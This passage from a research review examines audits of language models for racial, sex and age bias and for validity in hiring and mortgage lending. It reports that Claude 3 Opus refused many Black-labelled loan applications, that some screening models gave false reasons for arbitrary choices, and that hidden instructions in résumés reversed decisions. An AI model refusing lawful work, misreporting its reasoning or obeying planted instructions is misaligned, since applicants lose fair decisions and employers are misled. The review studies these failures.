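| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
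| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

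GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White applicants or men. Its racial gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. The model approved 91% of applicants, so the gap looks more serious in the rejection rates, which were about 10% for Black applicants and 8% for White ones.

Of the 13 later models, seven significantly favoured Black applicants and the other six showed no reliable difference. Nine of the 12 later models tested for sex significantly favoured women. The largest gap in the study was Claude 3 Haiku's 5.80 points in favour of women. That model approved only a quarter of applicants, so men's selection rate was about 0.79 times women's. This figure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning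 sign. Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants gives a ratio of about 0.93.

A name can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. Gemini-2.5-flash reached different decisions about a man and a woman with the same record in 3,759 pairs, nearly 8% of the total. It approved only the man in 1,873 of them and only the woman in 1,886, so the gap was close to zero. Some of these differences may be random, since a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero and the researchers don't report repeating any requests.

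GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the sex test, although Gao and colleagues used the same prompt and built the profiles in the same way. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers don't comment on these differences. Something other than the names may have changed between the two tests, so it is risky to compare a model's result on race with its result on sex.

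### Did the bias reverse?

Gao and colleagues interpret the table as a reversal between generations. In their view, the 2023 model discriminated as human employers did, while later models either favour the other group or treat both alike. The claim about later models is well supported for the ones they tested. They found no significant gap in favour of White applicants in 13 models from eight companies. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no such gap in hiring in their September 2026 test.

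The evidence about the earlier generation is much weaker because it comes from one model. Gao and colleagues call it GPT-3.5-turbo but don't say which version they used, and OpenAI released several under that name. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority candidates higher, as did Claude 2 and Claude Instant, which also date from 2023. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if all the models of that year had preferred White men.

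An and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with a simple reversal. They found lower scores for Black men in a set of five models, four of them from 2024. Both studies can be right, because Gao and colleagues report a racial gap only for men and women combined. Gao and colleagues had the data to calculate separate gaps for men and women, and publishing them would show whether the later models penalize Black men.

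Gao and colleagues also argue that models that favour Black applicants tend to favour women, which would suggest a common cause. That pattern depends on including GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the two preferences, calculated from the gaps in the table, is about 0.3 with that model and about −0.1 without it. Among the later models, a preference for Black applicants does not predict a preference for women.

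The proposed cause is post-training, the further training that developers use to correct a model's behaviour. Under this explanation, developers corrected too little at first, then too much, and have lately come closer to neutral. Gaebler and colleagues suggest something similar but say that the cause is unclear. Neither team tested the explanation directly by comparing a model before and after post-training. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so the explanation only works if developers changed how they did it. OpenAI's models fit the pattern, moving from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The latest model in the study, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants.

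A model's size may matter as well as its age. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant gap. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they changed applicants' sex and ethnicity and measured how far eight models' acceptance rates moved. On a scale where 1 is the fairest, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.71, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.51, and three small Llama models scored between 0.13 and 0.47. The score does not show which group each model favoured. Employers who run a small model on their own computers to save money or protect applicants' data should be especially careful to test it.

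The one-word answers are another limitation. Gao and colleagues turned off reasoning on the models that could work through a problem before answering. Many employers would leave it on, or at least ask for an explanation. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons made their models 15% to 26% less likely to hire anyone, depending on the names used. An effect that large on the overall hiring rate could also change which applicants are close to the cut-off, and therefore the gap.

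### Why the audits disagree

The year of the model can't be the whole explanation, because three audits of GPT-3.5 reached different conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues found White names slightly ahead on one prompt, Gaebler and colleagues found minority candidates ahead, and Gao and colleagues found White applicants ahead by 2 points. OpenAI's updates may account for some of this, but the prompts, jobs and applications also differed, and no one has run all three tests on a single version of the model.

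The format of the question explains some of the most alarming results. *Beyond the Name* (2026) gave nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of résumés and collected 41,717 choices. When the models had to choose one résumé from each pair, the impact ratio was 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. The researchers traced it to the answer format and the order of the résumés. Bloomberg's reporters shuffled their résumés, so order alone shouldn't have favoured any group, but they required GPT to pick a winner among eight nearly identical candidates. Their result may show how GPT breaks ties rather than how it would treat applicants who really differ.

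Which groups a model favours also depends on what it is asked to decide. In Gerszberg and colleagues' study, models favoured women for jobs and men for pay. Vohra and Ravikiran report that Nghiem and colleagues (2024) likewise found models favouring some groups when they compared candidates for a job and penalizing some when they set salaries. A company that uses a model to shortlist applicants and then to suggest their pay needs to test both uses.

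Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which may explain why their results differ so much from those for later chat models. Embedding models learn to place matching texts close together, and this training gives developers no obvious chance to discourage prejudiced answers. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by giving the same résumés and names to both kinds of model. The effect of name frequency is better established, because the result reversed when Wilson and Caliskan changed how common the names were. Nobody has shown that chat models react to rare names in the same way.

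Adding any name to a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares the same résumés with and without names. One Gemini model scored a poorly qualified applicant lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. A Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either a man's or a woman's name. If an auditor had compared only the Black-named résumé with the nameless one, the Gemini result would have looked like racial bias. Armstrong and colleagues left nameless résumés out of their analysis because those headed "anonymous" and "anonymized" got quite different scores.

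Country and language may also matter. Lippens (2024), a study that Armstrong and colleagues discuss, asked GPT in Dutch about applicants for jobs in the Netherlands. GPT was significantly less likely to select people with non-Dutch names for interview. Armstrong and colleagues ran a similar test in English for American jobs and found no significant racial difference, so Dutch employers can't rely on an American audit, even of the same model.

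### Dialect, disability, age and caste

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested dialect instead of names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit that reviews earlier work on bias, reports that they found models make covertly racist decisions from dialect alone. Models also responded more favourably when a person's group was stated openly than when the text only hinted at it. This could help explain why recent models do well in tests with names. A name like Lakisha Washington is a fairly open signal of race and appears in many published tests of discrimination. Developers may have trained models to ignore it without changing how the models respond to an applicant's way of writing.

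Hofmann and colleagues' finding matters more for cover letters and interviews than for résumés, which usually consist of short, formal phrases with little room for dialect. They did not test résumés. Gaebler and colleagues' audit could not have detected a penalty for dialect. Its applications included transcripts of candidates' speech, but the eight versions of each application differed only in the identity clues, so every version would have received the same penalty.

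The evidence on disability comes from one small experiment. According to Wilson and Caliskan, Glazko and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT résumés that mentioned disability in connection with an award. ChatGPT ranked these first in only 25% of cases, although an award should normally help an applicant. The result is concerning, but it covers one chatbot from 2024 and one way of disclosing a disability. Applicants also reveal disabilities through gaps in employment, part-time work or requests for adjustments, and a model might respond differently to each.

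There is even less evidence on age. The résumés that Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write were all for people who had graduated between 2010 and 2022, 72% of them since 2018. This shows that the model wrote about young applicants by default, but not how it would score older ones. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in each pair the same age. Age is harder to test than race, because an earlier graduation date makes an applicant look older but also adds years that the résumé must account for. Filling those years with work gives the older applicant more experience, and leaving them empty creates an unexplained gap, so either choice could change the score for reasons other than age.

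In India, surnames often reveal a person's caste, the hereditary social group they belong to. Roy and colleagues summarize research on whether models favour some castes, and the results conflict. Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Rao and colleagues (2025) changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, sex or region, and Roy and colleagues found none for caste-linked surnames on résumés. The studies used different materials, so they don't show whether the models differ or whether caste matters only in some tasks. An employer in India would have to test its own system with local surnames, since an audit based on American names doesn't measure caste bias.

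## Do language models pick the better-qualified applicant?

A score is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case how well qualified an applicant is for the job. Validity is separate from whether scores differ between groups. A model that shortlisted applicants by tossing a coin would pass a paired audit on average, because names would make no difference, but the employer would learn nothing about who could do the work. Validity also matters legally, because US employers may have to show that a practice is related to the job if it disadvantages a group.

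To test whether a model picks the better-qualified applicant, researchers need to know who that is. Some invent pairs of applicants in which one has every qualification the other has and at least one more. Others compare the model's scores with employers' past decisions, although employers make mistakes and can be biased. A few look at how applicants perform after they are hired.

### Pairs with a known winner

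Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested language models on pairs of invented résumés. They collected 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology jobs, and had language models write a résumé for each that met every requirement and nothing more. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 compared the résumés in each pair and could decline to choose.

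When the applicants differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger applicant in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83% or 90%, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% or 59%. When the applicants differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose the stronger one at least 98% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 86% or 97% of the time.

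A model can fail to pick the stronger applicant by picking the weaker one or by refusing to choose. Averaged over all the pairs, Llama-3.3-70B picked the stronger applicant 67% of the time, less often than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (73%). But the larger model refused to choose in 94% of its errors, while the smaller model picked the weaker applicant in 65% of its errors. The larger model therefore picked the weaker applicant in about 2% of pairs, and the smaller model in about 18%. An employer that passes undecided cases to a recruiter would do better with the larger model.

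Castleman and colleagues also tested equally qualified applicants. They reworded a résumé without changing the qualifications, gave the two versions different signals of race and sex, and counted how often a model declined to choose. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at least 95% of the time, but Gemma 3 12B declined 37% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 18%. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with a false reason, such as better formatting. When required to choose, models picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A model can therefore be good at recognising qualifications and still favour a group when applicants are equally qualified.

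Models did worse in more realistic tests. They chose the stronger applicant 9 percentage points less often on average when given résumés that people had posted on Reddit. Rewording the instructions by hand cut Gemma 3 12B's success rate from 96% to 69%. The tests are also easier than many real decisions, because one applicant in each pair is better wherever the two differ. Recruiters often have to weigh one person's longer experience against another's better degree, and these tests don't measure how well models do that.

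### Scores, pass/fail answers and comparisons

In November 2026, Roy and colleagues applied the same method to newer open-weight models and varied how they asked for the judgement. For each of 14 roles, they made a baseline résumé and 14 variants, seven with required qualifications removed and seven with preferred ones added, for a total of 210 résumés. The table shows the number of roles, out of 14, in which a model's judgement became less favourable after the researchers removed required qualifications.

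| Model | Pass/fail, one removed | Pass/fail, three removed | 0–100 score, one removed | 0–100 score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

Scores distinguished between better- and less-qualified applicants much better than pass/fail answers did. For the backend engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the applicant met three fewer requirements, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time.

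The scores in the table look somewhat better than they are because any fall in the average counts, however small, and random variation alone would produce a fall in about half of the roles. The size of the fall varied. Removing the backend engineer's database experience lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing experience of automated testing, another requirement, raised the score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 2 points.

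A checklist should be easier for a recruiter to verify than a score, but the models often failed to identify missing requirements. MiniMax-M3 identified 26% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87%. In comparisons between two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first.

Names had little effect on average. Roy and colleagues tried 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people and found significant differences only in Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

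The models' justifications were least reliable after someone had tampered with the process, for instance by hiding instructions in a résumé. The justification contained a new error or contradiction in all 93 cases where tampering reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

Some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about which qualifications matter. Roy and colleagues showed 15 human experts pairs of résumés that differed by one qualification, with the change highlighted. The experts agreed with the intended order in only about 80% of 186 judgements.

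### The same qualifications in different words

A valid score should not change much when an applicant describes the same experience differently. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested this with 102 invented applicants in 17 occupations. They wrote each applicant's résumé in five forms: an original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one polished by AI, and one with the jumbled text that software can produce when it extracts a résumé from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of applicants.

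Llama-3.1-8B gave the better-qualified applicant the higher score in 78.1% of pairs. But when both résumés changed from the original to another form, the result changed 29.6% of the time. Mistral-7B was right in 64.4% of pairs, and its results changed 41.4% of the time. A simple keyword-matching program's results changed only 4.0% of the time, but it scored the better-qualified applicant higher in just 48.8% of pairs, so stable results alone don't show that a screener is good.

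These figures probably overstate the problem for employers that use leading models. All six models were small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Llama-3.1-8B was also among the weaker models in Castleman and colleagues' tests. Some comparisons were between applicants designed to be equally good, so a tiny change in score was enough to alter the result. An employer can check its own model by having it score several versions of the same résumé.

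### Do models prefer text written by models?

Many applicants now use a language model to write their applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined whether this gives applicants an advantage. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. For each résumé, each model they tested wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the text, then chose between its own summary and the human one.

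Xu and colleagues found that the major models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjusting for measurable features of the writing. This is the chance of choosing the model's summary minus the chance of choosing the human one, so at 82 points a model chose its own about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

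The models' preferences among AI-written summaries were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own to those of other models. The models may therefore favor their own text over human text partly because they favor AI-polished prose in general. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced their preference for their own text over human text by 17% to 63%.

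The effect is probably smaller in real screening, because Xu and colleagues' models saw only the two summaries and no job description. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 applicants to each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, applicants who used the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average. When the evaluators also saw the CVs, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points.

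Even small differences can move an applicant across a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 applicants for each job by their CVs alone, then added letters from one model for the top 25 and from another for the bottom 25. In the worst combination, the stronger applicants used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger applicants lost their places because of the difference in models. About two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model.

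Pagan and colleagues argue that this penalizes applicants who can't afford a commercial model and run a small one on their laptop. But free chatbots are easier to use than a model on a laptop, so the worst combination is probably rare. The evaluators' preferences came from rewarding letters that closely matched the job advertisement, and an applicant can write such a letter without a language model.

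### Checking scores against employers' decisions

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose language models with a specialised model trained on hiring data. It used about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed. All the researchers worked for Eightfold, which makes the specialised model, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome.

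The main measure was how often a model scored a successful applicant higher than an unsuccessful one. Eightfold's model did so 85% of the time and the best general models 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Eightfold's advantage almost disappeared when each model accepted or rejected applicants using its own median score as the cut-off. Its model then scored 0.753 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.749.

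"Successful" here means the applicant reached a late stage such as an on-site interview or an offer, not that they did the job well. Eightfold trained its model on hiring data, so the model had an advantage in predicting employers' choices, including any bad ones. If recruiters had seen Eightfold's scores when making those choices, the comparison would favour its model even more.

Anzenberg and colleagues also report more equal selection rates for their model. Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for the best general model. The ratios compare different applicants with different qualifications, so they don't show that the general models would treat identical applicants differently. The study is useful evidence that training on hiring data can help, but an independent team would need to repeat it, preferably with data on job performance.

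### What happens after people start work

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions to study about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent that ran on a language model, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test. The study continued to follow applicants after they were hired.

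Of the applicants assigned to the voice agent, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those assigned to the voice agent were 6% more likely to be employed after a month, whereas we would expect them to be less likely if the extra offers had gone to weaker applicants. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

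The voice agent covered the required topics somewhat more consistently than the recruiters did, which may have given them better information. People made all the hiring decisions, so this supports using a language model to gather information but doesn't show that a model would make good decisions itself. However, about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews.

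The experiment covered one company and one type of job. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that current voice agents are probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG.

Random assignment matters here because people who complete an AI interview may differ from those who don't. In *Better Together* (2025), only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview for four real jobs completed it. Those who did may have wanted the job more, so if they turned out to be better employees, an employer could wrongly credit the interview. Jabarian and Henkel avoided this problem by comparing everyone assigned to each kind of interview, including those who dropped out.

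None of these studies shows whether applicants whose résumés a language model scores highly do better work once hired. To test that, an employer would have to hire some low-scoring applicants as well and compare how the two groups performed.

### When every employer rejects the same person

If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can usually apply to another. But if many employers use the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and it can arise even when employers use different models, if those models judge applicants similarly.

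*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 employers with the same job description each interview their top quarter of applicants. If the employers' choices were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used one model that ranked applicants the same way every time, 75% would get none.

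*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) looked for the source of this agreement. It tested ten open-weight models from ten developers, before and after post-training, by having each choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. All ten models rejected the same applicant in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. If each model had chosen by an independent coin toss, this would have happened about 0.1% of the time.

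Post-training also made the models better at choosing applicants by their qualifications, so some of the extra agreement is desirable, since good models should all reject a clearly weaker applicant. But the share of applicants whom every model rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, and age accounted for most of the difference. After post-training, models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. Bone and colleagues signalled age by changing the graduation date, so the models may have reacted partly to years unaccounted for in the work history.

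There is also evidence from real applicants, though not with language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics that judges applicants by how they play online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. The same analysis of Kline and colleagues' experiment on large US employers found no such excess, which is consistent with those employers making their decisions independently.

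Every pymetrics applicant would have passed at least one of the company's models if they had applied for every position. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared model leaves more people without jobs. Suppose ten employers each have one vacancy and 100 people apply to all of them. If the employers share a ranking, the first hires the top applicant, the second hires the next, and so on. Ten people get jobs and 90 don't, the same as if each employer used its own ranking. An applicant rejected by the first employer can still be hired by another, because higher-ranked applicants leave the pool as they accept jobs.

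This is a good objection to counting rejections alone, but it assumes that employers keep going down the list until they fill their vacancies. In practice, they may all pursue the same few applicants and leave some positions empty, a possibility the paper acknowledges. A shared model can also change who gets the jobs. If it underrates older applicants, every employer will underrate them, whereas with separate models some employers might not. But according to the paper, separate models could still exclude the same group for different reasons, so using a variety of models may not protect that group.

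## What do the experiments on credit show?

Lenders eventually learn which borrowers repaid, so they can check a scoring model against results, which few employers can do. Conventional models trained on repayment records still do most credit scoring, while language models mostly handle the documents and conversations around the decision. The best-known experiments, however, had language models make the lending decision. Models available in 2024 often recommended worse terms for Black applicants when told the applicant's race. Tests of newer models have mostly not found this disparity, but they covered approvals, not interest rates.

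### What lenders use language models for

Mortgage lenders have begun to use language models to help loan officers check files, the task that Toles and colleagues tested. Financial firms also use AI in customer service chatbots, as Cook and Kazinnik (2025) note in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, and increasingly use language models to sort and resolve complaints. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* describes a survey of over 150 people in the mortgage industry, which measured their interest in AI rather than their use of it. More than half named credit scoring analysis and AI-backed underwriting (assessing an applicant's risk) as the most transformational technology available to them in 2026.

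According to Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, language models are not normally used on their own as credit models, and they usually predict less well than conventional models from tables of figures. They are better suited to extracting inputs for a conventional model, though any bias in those inputs can carry over into the score.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and Juhasz, 2025) compared language models with LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning model, on real loan defaults. The language models identified key risk factors but ranked their importance differently. Their explanations often didn't match the factors that drove their predictions. This is a problem in the United States, where lenders must give refused applicants the reasons for the refusal.

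### Better prediction can widen a gap without using race

Replacing a crude model with a more accurate one can widen the gap in approval rates between groups, even if neither model uses race. Suppose a lender accepts default risks of up to 12%, and its applicants are 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, all with the same income. A model that uses only income estimates a 10% risk for everyone, so the lender approves all 200. A more accurate model also uses savings, and correctly estimates a 5% risk for people with savings and 15% for people without. If 70 people in group A and 30 in group B have savings, the lender now approves only those 100.

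The gap in approvals can widen even when both groups gain. If the lender accepts risks only up to 8%, it approves nobody with the old model, and with the new one it again approves 70 in one group and 30 in the other.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on US mortgages to compare default predictions from a traditional statistical model with those from machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. The researchers attributed most of this disparity to the machine learning model's ability to capture more complicated relationships between borrowers' finances and default, rather than to its working out applicants' race from other information.

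Automated underwriting in the United States shows a similar pattern. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo report in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that government systems approve minority applicants less often than White ones, even though the systems don't use race. A paired audit would therefore not detect the difference. Minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they own. Such factors explain most of the racial difference in lenders' refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remains, part of which reflects risks that the researchers could not observe directly.

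### One thousand mortgages under two races

Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested whether language models respond to race itself. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 from the data that US lenders report to the government. The public data leave out credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They then submitted every version twice, once with the applicant labelled Black and once White. The prompt also gave the applicant's income and debts, the loan amount, the property's value and the state. The model had to say whether to approve the loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

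In April 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for 96% of the White applicants and 87% of the Black applicants, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also suggested interest rates averaging 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

Lenders express differences in interest rates in *basis points*. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this difference was 35 basis points. The cost to a borrower follows from the formula for the monthly payment on a loan of *L* dollars, at a monthly interest rate *r*, over *n* months:

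payment = *L* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

For a 30-year loan of $300,000, the monthly payment is about $1,799 at a yearly rate of 6.00% and $1,867 at 6.35%. The extra 35 basis points cost the borrower $68 a month, or about $24,500 over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues also expressed the effect of race in credit-score points. Raising the score by 61 points increased GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap of 8.5 percentage points was equivalent to about 120 credit-score points (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). The effect of race on interest rates was equivalent to about 30 credit-score points.

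### Eight models and the riskiest applicants

The team gave the same applications to seven other models. In the table, a positive approval gap means a higher approval rate for White applicants, and a positive interest difference means a higher interest rate for Black applicants. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Model | Approved, White | Approved, Black | Approval gap, White minus Black (points) | Interest rate, Black minus White (basis points) |
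|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | +31.9* | +47* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | +8.3* | +37* |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | −0.3 | +9* |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | +8.5* | +35* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | +1.1* | +19* |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | +9.8* | +24* |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0 | +7* |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | +0.3 | +24* |

All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Three of them, GPT-4 and both Llama models, showed no significant gap in approvals, so a lender that tested only approvals would have passed them.

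Averaged across models, the effect of race was equivalent to 52 credit-score points for approval and about 22 for interest rates. These equivalents are a poor measure of how unequally a model treats applicants, because they also rise when credit scores have little effect on its decisions. Claude 3 Sonnet's approval gap was only 1.1 percentage points, but this was equivalent to roughly 75 credit-score points because the model approved almost everyone regardless of score. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a gap of nearly 32 percentage points, equivalent to only about 67 credit-score points.

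Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about a quarter of the applications labelled Black, even after ten attempts, but almost none of those labelled White. The refusals often included the explanation that race should play no part in lending decisions. If a lender had used the model, the refusals would themselves have been a form of unequal treatment, because many Black applicants would have had no decision from it.

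The differences were larger for riskier applicants. For applicants with a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap rose to 13.3 points and its interest difference to 47 basis points. Bowen and colleagues calculate that a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest on a $334,000 loan over 30 years. High debts relative to income, or a large loan relative to the property's value, also widened the approval gap.

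GPT-4 Turbo also gave Hispanic applicants worse terms than White ones, but the gap was smaller than for Black applicants. It approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and suggested interest rates 17 basis points higher for them. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

### Names, cities and one line about bias

Few lenders would put an applicant's race in a prompt, so Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that most Americans perceive as Black or White. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 points in favour of White names, and its interest rate gap fell to 10 basis points. In another test, they gave the applicant's city, choosing the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state. Interest rates were 6 basis points higher for the cities with more Black residents, and approvals did not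 differ significantly. Cities differ in more than race, so the result for names is better evidence of racial bias. The effects in both tests are much smaller than the 8.5 points and 35 basis points usually quoted from this study.

The researchers then tried an *anti-bias prompt*, an instruction not to let protected characteristics affect the decision. They put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared, and its interest difference fell from 35 to 14 basis points. A version that told the model to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest difference.

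The sentence about bias also lowered suggested rates by about 11 basis points for White applicants and 32 for Black applicants, and it reduced the effect of credit scores on the rate. A lender that added the sentence to reduce discrimination would also lend at lower rates, so it would need to check that those rates still covered its losses. The team tested these instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo, and only with race stated outright. Bowen and colleagues' slides for a January 2026 conference repeat the main results without adding newer models.

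### Could differences in risk explain the higher rates?

In another test, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages. The records included real credit scores and showed who had fallen behind on payments by late 2024. When the prompt didn't include race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested higher rates for the borrowers who later fell behind. But the rates didn't significantly help predict who would fall behind once the researchers accounted for the credit score, which was already in the prompt. This suggests that a lender that already has credit scores would gain little from paying for the model's assessment.

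When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates for Black and White borrowers did not differ significantly after adjustment for credit score, debts and loan size. When it included borrowers' actual race, Black borrowers' rates were 43 basis points higher than White borrowers' after the same adjustment. The researchers found no significant difference in late payment between the two groups, and argue that charging Black borrowers more would therefore not maximize profit.

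The late-payment data are too limited to show whether Black borrowers fall behind more often. The estimated rate was 1.1 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, but the 95% interval runs from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, in a sample where about 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The sample also excludes everyone whom lenders refused. But lenders are not allowed to charge a borrower more because of race, even if doing so is profitable, so the case against the model doesn't depend on these data.

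### Simple and detailed prompts

Cook and Kazinnik tested five models, current in July 2024, that a bank can download and run on its own computers. They created 197 imaginary applicants whose finances resembled those of real mortgage borrowers. A simple prompt described a Black or White man walking into a bank for a loan and gave his credit score. An expanded prompt described a mortgage application and added the applicant's income, the loan amount, and the ratios of loan to property value and of debt to income. In another test, they replaced the race label with the applicant's university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black.

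The table shows how many more basis points, on average, the models charged Black applicants or Howard graduates. Negative figures mean the models charged these applicants less.

| Model | Simple, race stated | Expanded, race stated | Simple, university | Expanded, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 | +5 | +42 | +4 |
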